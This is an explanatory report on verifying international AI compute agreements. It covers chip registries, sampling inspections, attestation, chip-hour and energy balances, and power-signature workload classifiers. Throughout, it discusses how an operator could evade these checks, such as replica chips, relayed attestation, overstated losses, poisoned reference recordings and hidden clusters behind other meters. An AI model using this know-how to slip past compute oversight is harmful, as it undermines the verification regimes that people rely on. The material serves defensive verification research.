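Failure statistics can expose only crude cheating. An operator who reported 5,000 broken chips in a year would attract attention, but one who reported 900 when 450 had failed might not. Having the manufacturer or an inspector examine every chip reported as broken is safer. The real failure rate then hardly matters, because the operator has to hand over a dead chip with the right identity for each one reported.

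### How many chips to check

Checking all 100,000 chips would be slow, so inspectors can instead check a sample, picking serial numbers at random from the operator's list. If 1,000 of the chips, or 1%, are missing, each pick has a 99% chance of being a chip that is present. The chance that 300 picks are all present is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

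Smaller diversions take far more work to find:

| Chips missing from 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips that is missing. Detecting that 1,000 chips are missing from a fleet of a million takes about 3,000 checks.

Shavit assumes that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so 300 checks would take less than four months. Baker estimated the workload for all the world's chips, using a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion. For a 90% chance of detecting a violation that used 10,000 to 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to make 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. At Shavit's pace, that would take 58 to 580 inspectors, compared with the roughly 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

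This arithmetic assumes that every check is independent. Chips often come eight to a server, and a thief would probably take whole servers. If inspectors saved time by opening 38 servers and checking all 304 chips inside, their chance of finding a gap would fall from 95% to 32%, because they would have made only 38 independent checks. They also have to draw their sample from the full list of sites, because checking chips in one building can't show whether any are missing from the others.

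A sample detects missing chips well but gives only a rough estimate of how many are missing. If three of the 300 sampled chips are absent, the fleet could be missing anywhere from about 200 to 2,900 chips, so a full count has to follow.

Operators might also move chips during a visit, so that inspectors count them twice or never see a suspicious one. Baker proposes watching the exits. He also suggests that sites hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them, so that an operator can't keep telling inspectors that a chip they ask to see has just been shipped.

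### Beyond the serial number

A serial-number label does not prove that the chip it identifies is present. In a 2026 US indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China, while non-working replicas with serial-number stickers took their place at inspections. An inspector therefore has to confirm that the object is a real chip of the declared model, that it works, and that it is the specific chip recorded in the books.

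Manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, so an inspector can read it electronically and compare it with the label. Many advanced chips also contain a secret cryptographic key. In a process called attestation, the inspector's computer sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer checks the signature. Because attestation takes time, Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming by attestation with the chip powered on.

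Attestation proves that something with the right key has answered. A replica could pass the question over the network to the real chip in another country, so the inspector should disconnect the server first. Somebody might also extract the key and put it in another device. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find. Timing a short calculation at full speed would also test the chip, since an older or partly broken one would take too long.

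Even a genuine chip might be brought into the building only for the inspection. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the declared chips and then install cameras, as they do at nuclear sites, to check that none leave.

### Registries and inspection schemes

All these checks need a trustworthy list of who owns which chip. Shavit's 2023 proposal would start tracking chips at the factory. Fewer than two dozen plants could then make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind suited to efficient training, so an international group of governments could monitor their output. Each wafer, the silicon disc that holds many unfinished chips, would travel under guard to the plants that cut and package it. Whoever last held a missing item would be responsible for it. A directory would link each finished chip to its first owner and record later sales or damage.

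Avellar and Grunewald propose a more limited approach that the US could introduce within about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, already receives export filings that show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many it still has. The bureau requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centres in one special authorisation programme, and could extend this requirement to others. It could also create a central registry of serial numbers and owners.

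With a registry, officials could check chips without site visits. They would pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A chip smuggled abroad would be hard to retrieve in time. Avellar and Grunewald say that such requests would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make, but that depends on the sampling rate. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, 300 requests a year would add about two-thirds to the 450 expected replacements, though this is less than one chip a day.

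Officials could also estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. If the answer comes back within a millisecond, the chip can't be more than 150 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. But internet connections are slower than that, and if officials allow for ordinary delays, an owner with an unusually fast private line could make a distant chip seem close. The method also works only when a chip is running and online, so it can't locate chips in warehouses or shipments. Nvidia is developing a version, and a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips passed a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2026.

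### Weighting chips by peak rating

In a simple count, an old chip and a new one are equal. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the company's 450 failed A100s with H100s. The number of chips stays the same, but their combined peak speed on 16-bit numbers rises from 1.4 × 10^17 to about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. To catch this, a verifier can multiply the number of chips of each model by that model's peak rating and balance the totals. This adds no measurement error, because every chip of a model gets the same agreed rating.

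Agreeing on the rating is the difficult part. Nvidia rates the A100 at 19.5 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. A fleet of 100,000 A100s therefore has a capacity of 1.95 × 10^18 operations per second at the 32-bit rating, or 6.24 × 10^19 at the 8-bit rating, which is 32 times as high.

A treaty could specify one format, but newer chips often gain speed from formats that older ones lack. An older chip might perform 1 quadrillion operations per second in 16-bit format and 2 quadrillion in 8-bit, its fastest, while a newer chip performs 2 quadrillion in 16-bit and 8 quadrillion in 4-bit. Under a 16-bit cap, an operator could replace two old chips with one new one without changing its official total. If its engineers then learned to train models in 4-bit format, its usable capacity would be 8 quadrillion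 operations per second instead of 4. Rating each chip by its fastest format would avoid this, but would penalise operators whose work needs higher precision. The parties would have to choose a convention and revise it as training methods change.

### Rules that a chip balance can verify

If the records are complete, a chip balance can verify rules that concern only the possession of chips, such as a cap on ownership, a freeze on new purchases, a ban on transfers to certain buyers, or a promise to destroy old hardware. Baker's hypothetical treaty would also restrict high-end chips to factories, data centres, stores and destruction plants, except for a limited time in transit between them.

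An ownership cap can also rule out very large training runs. At the 10^15 FLOP/s that Shavit uses for an H100, 100,000 chips can perform at most 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. One of his projected runs needs 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take that fleet about four years. But a smaller projected run, of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, would take it only 15 days at peak speed. To enforce a training limit that low, the verifier also has to know what the chips were doing.

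The cap also has to cover the right group of owners. A company that owns 100,000 chips can rent another 100,000 from a cloud provider, and a government might make several firms contribute to a single run. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from their combined stock. This requires more checks because the chips used for the run are a smaller share of the combined stock.

### Chips that never entered the books

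A chip balance can show no discrepancy even when it omits thousands of chips. If a company owns 103,000 chips and declares 100,000 at the first inventory, the other 3,000 appear in neither the opening nor the closing count. Random checks won't find them either, because inspectors draw the serial numbers from the same incomplete list. To find them, inspectors have to search server rooms for unlisted chips and look for rooms missing from the plans.

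Nuclear history suggests that this is the more serious risk. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. Several states built secret facilities instead. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of them mainly from intelligence agencies. The accounts may have deterred theft from declared plants, but they could not reveal undeclared ones.

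One remedy is to draw up a worldwide balance. If factories have made 5 million chips, and owners have registered or verifiably destroyed 4.8 million, 200,000 are unaccounted for, even if each owner's own accounts balance. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the narrow chip supply chain to searching for secret data centres, which are hard to detect and can work together on a single training run.

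The factory's own figures then need checking. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each, and 70% of the chips work. If the manufacturer reports 68%, 12,000 working chips are left out of the count before they have an owner. Inspectors could prevent this by also counting the defective chips, since the two counts must add up to 600,000. Baker also suggests putting instruments on the production machines, monitoring purchases of materials and checking everything that leaves the site.

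None of this accounts for chips that manufacturers sold before monitoring began. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands were already in use and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. Manufacturers have sold many more since. If 200,000 chips as fast as an H100 stayed unregistered, they could perform up to 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and a balance of the registered chips could not rule out secret training runs below that size. Shavit expects old chips to matter less as newer ones become faster, but that takes years and helps only if the new chips enter the registry when they leave the factory.

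## Accounting for chip-hours

If inspectors have confirmed that a site holds 10,000 chips, they also know how much chip time it had: 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. They still have to find out what the chips did in that time. Every chip-hour belongs under one of four headings:

chips × hours = declared use + idle time + downtime + unexplained use

Declared use covers jobs that the operator has reported and the verifier has confirmed. A chip is idle when it is ready for work but has none, and down when it is broken, switched off or under maintenance. The rest is unexplained use, which is unaccounted compute measured in chip-hours.

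### A balance that always closes

Like the simpler split into busy and idle time, this equation always balances. An operator can bring unexplained use down to zero by overstating idle time.

Data centres already keep accounts of this kind. Slurm, a program that many clusters use to assign jobs to chips, divides a cluster's time into allocated, down, idle and a few other categories. SchedMD's *sreport*, the manual page for its reporting tool, defines idle time as time in none of the other categories. If Slurm takes a chip out of service while a job still holds it, the same minutes count as both allocated and down. When the sum of allocated time and downtime exceeds the time the cluster had, the software reduces the downtime until the total fits and writes a warning in a log. That is reasonable for sharing a cluster among its users, but a verifier would want to see the discrepancy.

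Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for auditing cloud companies has a similar weakness. A provider would calculate each customer's operations from peak speed, utilisation, active time and number of chips, then add up the jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours it billed. If nobody has measured utilisation, the provider can apply a default value to the billed hours, but then the operation count is only the billed hours converted to another unit. The comparison could catch an omitted job, but it could not show that a customer did more work than the provider assumed.

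To avoid this, the verifier needs its own evidence of how long the chips were idle or down. It also needs to confirm for itself that the declared jobs ran, for instance by re-running parts of them.

### Checking idle time and downtime

It helps to know how much downtime and idle time is normal. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, its Polaris supercomputer was available for 97.7% of 2024 and had a utilisation of 94.7%. If utilisation means the share of available time that jobs occupied, Polaris was down for 2.3% of the year and idle for 5.2%. A 10,000-chip site with the same record would have about 166,000 chip-hours of downtime and 373,000 of idle time a month. Excluding planned maintenance, Polaris was available 99.6% of the time, so most of its downtime was planned. An operator could announce planned downtime in advance so that inspectors could check it as it happened.

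Other sites may differ a lot from Polaris, partly because "idle" has no single definition. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 chips at a university for 31 days. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the chips were active for only 61% of the time Slurm assigned to the job. For 24%, they had no program loaded, often because the job was still downloading data. For the remaining 15%, a program was loaded but did almost nothing.

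That last figure depends on the definition of inactivity. Lei and colleagues counted a chip as inactive if its computing and memory activity stayed below 5%, and its communication below 1 GB/s, for at least five seconds. By that definition, chips with a program loaded were inactive 19% of the time. Counting pauses as short as one second raised the figure to 24%, and requiring ten seconds lowered it to 16%. The kind of work mattered more. The figure was 13% for training but 61% for services that answer queries as they arrive, because the model stays loaded between queries. A verifier and an operator would have to agree on a definition for each kind of work before they could debate the figures.

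Baker and colleagues suggest measuring chip-hours with electricity meters on the unit that supplies each server, and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. A meter is a good check on downtime, since a server that is switched off draws almost no power, but it is less reliable for identifying idle chips. In one job that Lei and colleagues recorded, a chip drew about 110 watts while its program was inactive and 35 watts once the program had ended. In a separate experiment, power was still elevated after 34 minutes of inactivity. An agreement could require operators to unload all programs from chips that they declare idle, and to explain any power draw above the baseline. This would be a burden for query services, which keep models loaded to answer quickly.

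A verifier can also use timed challenges to test whether a chip declared idle is really idle. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studies challenges in which the verifier's computer sends a calculation based on fresh random numbers and measures how long the chip takes to return the right answer. Some challenges multiply large matrices, others search for a number or work through a long chain of steps, and one checks whether data are really in the chip's own memory. A chip that is busy with another job tends to answer late. If a tenth of the declared idle time was actually busy, 44 challenges at random moments would have a 99% chance of hitting at least one busy period. That assumes the operator has no warning and a late answer is unmistakable, but Monfared and colleagues present their tests as indicators of use, not proof of it.

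### From operations to chip-hours

Declared use is harder to enter in the balance because the verifier has to convert it from operations to chip-hours. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to handle this using sensors outside the chips. Option B estimates operations from measured power, so it accounts for use in energy, while options A and C work in chip-hours.

Option A assumes that the operator ran the declared jobs efficiently:

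chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

Suppose each of the 10,000 chips can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, meters show that all of them were on throughout the month, and the verifier has confirmed declared jobs that total 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At an MFU of 40%, a chip does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP of useful work in an hour, so the jobs account for 6.25 million chip-hours and leave 950,000, or 13% of the chip-hours, unexplained. At an MFU of 50%, the jobs account for only 5 million, and 31% are unexplained.

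| Assumed MFU | Accounted for (million chip-hours) | Unexplained (million chip-hours) | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7.14 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 40% | 6.25 | 0.95 | 13.2% |
| 45% | 5.56 | 1.64 | 22.8% |
| 50% | 5.00 | 2.20 | 30.6% |
| 100% | 2.50 | 4.70 | 65.3% |

The bottom row needs no judgement about the operator's engineers, because no chip can exceed its peak. The declared jobs must therefore have taken at least 2.5 million chip-hours. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) starts from this limit to build a worst case in which all the remaining time is free for hidden work. This assumption is safe but weak, because it leaves almost two-thirds of the site's chip-hours unexplained.

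Genuine idle time and downtime account for part of each gap. If the site had as much of both as Polaris, and the verifier confirmed it, unexplained use would fall to about 412,000 chip-hours (5.7%) at an MFU of 40%, or 1.66 million (23%) at 50%.

The verifier must not deduct the same time twice. An MFU averaged over a whole job already allows for the time the chips spent waiting for data. If a training job has an average MFU of 40% and its chips are inactive for 13% of the time, as in the university cluster, their MFU while active is 46%. A verifier who enters the waiting time as idle must use 46% for the rest of the job. Using 40% would make the job account for more time than it took and could conceal unexplained use.

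How much a gap matters depends on the rule and on the size of the site. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. At an MFU of 40%, the 950,000 unexplained chip-hours could have supplied about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Hiding a run of that size would take about six years of such gaps at this site, but only 22 days at a site with a million chips and the same percentage gap.

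### Choosing the utilisation

MFUs of 40% and 50% are both plausible for training a large model. Meta reported 38–43% for the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, depending on how it arranged the chips. Across that range, the unexplained share in the example runs from 9% to 19%. To notice hidden work that used 1% of the site's time, the verifier would have to know the MFU to within about half a percentage point. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's training speed varied with temperature by 1–2% over a day. A 1% change that lasted all month would shift the balance by about 62,000 chip-hours, the output of 87 chips.

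Baker and colleagues give an MFU range of below 1% to around 90% for all kinds of work, which is too wide to use. At 1%, the declared jobs would have taken 250 million chip-hours, 35 times what the site had, and at 90% they would have taken 2.8 million. The verifier therefore needs a separate MFU for each kind of job. This is especially important for work with a low MFU, because a small number of operations can take many chip-hours. A query service that performed 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, 0.4% as many operations as the training jobs, would account for 200,000 chip-hours at an MFU of 5%. If its true MFU was 10%, it would have needed only half of those hours, and the rest would be unexplained.

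Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to choose a figure. The rougher way is to look at what other engineers have achieved with similar jobs on similar clusters, and the more precise way is to model the job and the hardware and calculate the best possible MFU. They expect significant uncertainty to remain either way. A verifier could also time a short stretch of the declared job on the operator's own chips, but an operator who hoped to hide work later would have a reason to run slowly during the test.

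The verifier can err in either direction. If it assumes 35% and the operator's engineers actually achieve 50%, the books show a gap of less than 1%, while 2.2 million chip-hours are free for other work. If it assumes 50% and an honest operator achieves 35%, the books show 2.2 million chip-hours missing when almost none are. The number of chips and the declared work are the same in both cases, so the verifier can't distinguish them from the balance alone.

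The high MFU that Baker and colleagues prefer makes the second mistake more likely, because an honest operator may have less experienced engineers or may accept lower efficiency to answer queries faster. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that helping such operators catch up means handing over technology, though the gains are limited when many developers already reach 50%. A state would still find it awkward to teach a rival to train models faster. An alternative is to treat a gap under option A as a reason to investigate further, not as an accusation, but that requires another method of investigation.

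### Matching physical signatures

Option C does not use an MFU. The verifier counts a chip-hour as accounted for if measurements from that hour resemble those from a job it has already verified. The pattern it compares, called a physical signature, might be the chip's power draw over time or the flow of data in and out. If the chips were active for 6.7 million chip-hours and the signature matched for 6.65 million, 50,000 chip-hours are unexplained, however efficiently the engineers used the chips. The two options can also support each other. If the operator's engineers raise their MFU above the assumed value, the change may produce an unfamiliar signature.

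The verifier first has to know what signature the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues suggest running the work on similar chips that the verifier trusts, or calculating the signature from a model of the job. Scher and Thiergart describe giving the verifier temporary access to the operator's hardware to record the signature of permitted work there. This avoids errors that could arise if two chips of the same model behave slightly differently.

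*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this second approach on one Nvidia H200. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current during idle periods, inference, training and some non-AI work. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of these three activities, with no examples of training. The model scored each five-second window of current for how unusual it was, and an alarm started when the scores for three out of five consecutive windows exceeded a threshold.

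The test day contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, each lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases, an alarm was already active when the training began. Kimpson counted these as detections but excluded them from the median delay.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips.

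For a balance of chip-hours, the share of windows that the model misjudges matters more than the number of alarms. The model wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows during declared text generation. If that rate held across a site with 6.7 million active chip-hours, about 40,000 chip-hours would look unexplained, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that a small error in MFU can produce. But Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, while a large site might run dozens of much larger models on thousands of connected chips.

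The result also depends on a reference recording that covers all declared activity and contains nothing undeclared. Kimpson's reference had two parts, one to fit the model and one to set the threshold. When idling was missing from both, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of declared idle time, so a verifier would soon have noticed the mistake. When idling was missing only from the first part, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Undeclared training during the reference recording can also make the monitor miss violations, with no false alarms to reveal the problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier control the recording and spread it over several sessions. The verifier should also periodically test the monitor with work that it should flag but that closely resembles the declared work.

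An alarm means that the chip did something undeclared, though not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. This suits a chip-hour balance, which is meant to show whether each hour has an explanation. A match is less conclusive because the experiment used only one model for inference, so it didn't test whether the monitor could tell declared inference from undeclared inference on a different model.

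### Classifying workloads

Two other studies trained classifiers to recognise kinds of work directly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used an external probe on an H200, as Kimpson did. It found that training stands out mainly when the chip updates the model's weights, a step that is limited by memory speed and makes the current unusually quiet. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use.

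| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Supply current, sampled 10 million times a second | Nine built-in readings, once a second |
| Hardware | One H200 | Nine chip models, from laptop to data centre |
| Data | 930 five-second recordings | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours |
| Workloads | 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | Training, inference and non-AI tasks |
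| Categories | Training, inference or non-AI | Training or not |
| Headline accuracy | 97%, on models absent from its training data | 98.2% |
| Main requirement | Physical access to each chip | Readings that the operator can't falsify |

The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier chose among three categories and Rahman and Tajdari's chose between two. Both figures also apply to operators who are not trying to hide anything. Against the hardest disguises that the classifiers had not seen before, detection fell to 48–88% for Gargiulo and Kulp and 43–87% for Rahman and Tajdari. An additional rule raised Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate to at least 98%.

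Other work mislabelled as training would also add up. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled 3.06% of non-training work as training. At that rate, a 10,000-chip site that did only inference would appear to do about 220,000 chip-hours of training in a month. The verifier could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more real training.

A classifier might also do worse on unfamiliar hardware or software. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by training theirs on eight of nine chip models and testing it on the one left out, and it was at least 99.4% accurate every time. Kimpson's test of two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp was less encouraging. While the H200 was processing prompts, one classifier labelled every window as training, and the other labelled 2.4% of windows as training. Gargiulo and Kulp had also used an H200, so the difference must come from the software, the recording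 equipment or the individual chip.

In a chip-hour balance, a classifier can check how the operator has divided its declared time. If the operator reports 5 million chip-hours of inference and the classifier finds training in 300,000 of them, those hours need another explanation. The classifier helps little with chips declared for training, because an undeclared training run looks like a declared one. For those chips, the verifier still has to confirm what each run produced and how much time it should have taken.

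All three studies need measurements from individual chips. Rahman and Tajdari's readings cost almost nothing to collect, but they are trustworthy only if the chip protects them from the operator's software. The paper lists several hardware features that would have to be in place first. An external probe avoids that problem, but a site with 10,000 chips might need 10,000 probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect inspectors would have to be on site continuously.

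One meter for a whole building would be much simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a site where the chips in a training run alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, which makes the site's power rise and fall. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator didn't try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the simulations, the large run accounted for 90% of the peak power that AI work drew, and several smaller training jobs ran in the background whether or not the large one was present. The method can therefore show that one large run dominates a site declared for inference, but it can't measure how many chip-hours went into smaller ones.

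## Balancing energy

A building's power meter also records how much energy the site uses. Of the quantities that could be used for a compute balance, only energy is physically conserved, so any energy that enters a data centre either leaves or remains inside.

### Electricity in, heat out

The balance area is everything behind the site's connection to the grid. If the site exports no electricity, then over any period

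grid electricity + on-site generation = heat released + increase in stored energy

Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so a verifier could measure the same energy twice, once at the electricity meter and once, in a water-cooled building, from the flow and temperature rise of the coolant. Inspectors already take the coolant measurement at some research reactors.

To look for undeclared equipment, the verifier would divide the electricity among the site's known uses. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100 chips does this for 30 days. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 server draws about 1 kW per chip, which covers its processors, memory and fans as well as the AI chip itself. Cooling varies more from site to site. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*,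 describe a Meta data centre that budgeted 300 kW for cooling and other mechanical equipment for every 2.7 MW of computing equipment. With that ratio, the account might look like this:

| Entry | MWh | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | 8,280 | Meter at the grid connection |
| On-site generation | 6 | Generator meters and fuel records |
| Total supply | 8,286 | |
| Servers | 7,200 | Meters on the racks |
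| Cooling | 800 | Meters on fans, pumps and chillers |
| Losses in transformers and converters | 249 | Calculation from equipment ratings |
| Increase in battery charge | 1 | Battery readings |
| Total explained | 8,250 | |
| Unexplained | 36 | |

The gap is 0.4% of the supply. It equals a constant load of 50 kW, enough to run and cool about 45 more chips.

The least reliable entry is the loss in transformers and converters, which the verifier has to calculate because no meter records it directly. If the equipment lost 3.4% of the supply instead of 3.0%, there is no gap. An operator could exaggerate these losses to hide a load, much as a nuclear operator could overstate the plutonium in its waste.

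Stored energy matters little over a month. A battery that could run this site for ten minutes holds about 1.9 MWh, or 0.02% of the month's supply. Storage matters much more over seconds or minutes. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of data-centre power systems, explains that batteries, converters and cooling equipment all shape a site's demand on the grid. A reading at the grid connection can therefore differ from what the chips are drawing at that moment.

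According to Parshall, billing meters for large customers generally have an error limit of 0.2% or 0.1%. At 0.2%, the grid reading could be wrong by about 17 MWh, less than half the gap. But the sensors that feed a meter add their own error. At a substation on the Caltech campus, the meter and sensors together had a rated error of 1–1.5%, which for the grid reading here would be at least 83 MWh. An error of 1–1.5% is no better than the 1% the IAEA expects when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance.

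Readings from inside the building may need correcting too. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overstate consumption, so Meta calibrates them against sensors on the panels that each feed several racks. A verifier who used the uncorrected readings would attribute too much electricity to the declared servers, which could conceal an undeclared load.

### Finding undeclared loads

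Parshall tested this kind of balance on part of Caltech's electricity network. He measured the power flowing in at the substation, then subtracted the readings of the meters further down and a constant of about 77 kW for losses. In two later weeks, the remainder typically fluctuated by 3.6–5.3 kW. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s at a small site with less efficient cooling would add about 26 kW when switched on, five to seven times the typical fluctuation.

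That margin is thin, because ordinary equipment produced a jump of 19–24 kW about once a day, even with readings averaged over a minute or two. A single jump of 26 kW is therefore weak evidence. The constant is a more serious weakness, because it includes any steady load that has no meter. A cluster that was already running when monitoring began would be included in the constant and show up only when it stopped or restarted. A chip balance similarly misses chips that were left out of the first inventory.

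Utilities have long used such balances to detect electricity theft. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, installed or adapted some 9,000 devices to compare the power entering parts of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each growing site drew 20–40 kW, about as much as a 16-chip cluster.

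But the growers were easier to find because they bypassed their meters. An AI developer who pays for the electricity leaves no gap in the grid's balance, so officials would have to look for suspicious customers instead. A cluster that runs day and night has an unusually steady load. Of 796 buildings in a measured sample that averaged more than 50 kW, only six used power that evenly. An operator could hide the cluster behind the meter of a factory or another large customer. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips this way, and that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 such sites. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 130 sites within two years, provided that inspectors always recognise a cluster when they visit.

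An energy balance can therefore help find undeclared chips, but it can't show what the declared chips are doing. If the operator of the 10,000-chip site switched 1,000 chips from the declared training to a secret run that drew the same power, the servers would still use 7,200 MWh, the cooling system would still remove the heat, and 36 MWh would still be unexplained. The finished model holds no measurable part of the energy that went into it. Because the balance closes equally well whatever the chips compute, a verifier has to convert joules into operations to account for computing.

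### Option B: estimating operations from power

Baker and colleagues propose this conversion as option B of their compute accounting. The verifier measures the chips' power, multiplies it at each moment by the number of operations they can perform per joule, and adds up the results:

total operations from t₁ to t₂ = ∫ P(t) × (operations per joule at time t) dt

The second factor changes with the work and the state of the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating it from temperature, power, available cooling, hardware age and tests on reference chips.

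The result includes repeated operations, which declarations usually leave out, so the verifier has to scale the declared figure up:

operations accounted for = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

Suppose the power readings imply 1.125 × 10^25 hardware operations and the verifier has confirmed declared jobs of 9 × 10^24 model operations. If the chips repeated calculations as often as in the earlier one-chip example, HFU ÷ MFU is 1.25 and the declared jobs account for all the hardware operations. The verifier's safest assumption is a ratio of 1, meaning no repeats, but that leaves 20% of an honest operator's operations unexplained. An agreement could ban repeats, but training would be substantially less efficient. Option B suits inference better because the ratio there is normally 1.

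The verifier also has to know what kind of work used the energy. Baker and colleagues expect that power readings might yield only a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was answering queries. The operator would then have to show the results of one of these options.

An operator could abuse a menu by secretly swapping jobs between servers. Suppose that, for the same energy, one server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. If it swapped the jobs, it did 400 operations but declared only 200. Baker and colleagues would reject declarations that assign work to servers this inefficiently, since honest operators would have little reason to make them.

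Estimating operations per joule is easier if the operator runs its chips as fast as power and temperature allow, because the verifier can then model one likely setting. But operators sometimes have good reasons to use less power. Ardestani and colleagues at Meta planned for chips running at about 80% of their maximum power so that the same electricity supply could support more chips. The effect on speed depended on the task. Lowering the power limit of Nvidia's GB200 from 1,200 to 1,000 watts did not slow the chip's memory, but a further cut to 800 watts slowed it by 15%. Multiplications that did relatively few operations for each byte of data hardly slowed at any of the limits tested.

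If the meter is on the chip's own power supply, the verifier has to estimate only the chip's efficiency. A meter further away also records the energy used by other processors, network equipment and cooling, and the verifier has to subtract each with some error. But a few standard meters can cover a whole building, whereas Baker and colleagues note that measuring each chip precisely might mean altering the servers to fit thousands of devices.

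### What moves the energy per operation

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues examined how far this conversion can be trusted if the operator is trying to deceive the verifier. They model a chip's power as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the overhead: the power that the chip draws whether or not it is calculating. If a chip draws 370 watts and 70 watts of that is overhead, 300 watts remain for operations. At 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation, the chip is performing 300 trillion operations a second. At 2 picojoules it is performing 150 trillion. The meter reads 370 watts in both cases.

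The energy per operation comes from the physics of switching transistors:

r = αCV² ÷ N

C is the capacitance of the chip's circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the voltage, and N is the number of operations completed per cycle. Clock speed does not appear because a faster clock increases switching and operations in the same proportion. It still matters indirectly, since chips generally need a higher voltage to run faster.

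Kimpson and colleagues measured r on an Nvidia A100 that repeatedly multiplied 2,048 by 2,048 matrices. They tested 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two ways of using memory. They knew exactly how many operations each multiplication took, so they could divide the total energy by the number of operations. The combination that used the least energy, 8-bit integers that were all zero, took 0.786 picojoules per operation. The one that used the most, 32-bit numbers chosen to switch as many circuits as possible, took 19.5 picojoules. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from 1.8 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations.

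| Factor | Effect on energy per operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times | Measured |
| Data values | 1.88 times | Measured |
| Memory access | 1.04 times | Measured |
| Voltage | About 1.5 times | Estimated |

Number format has the largest effect because longer numbers need more circuitry. It is also the easiest factor to check, if the verifier can re-run part of the declared job.

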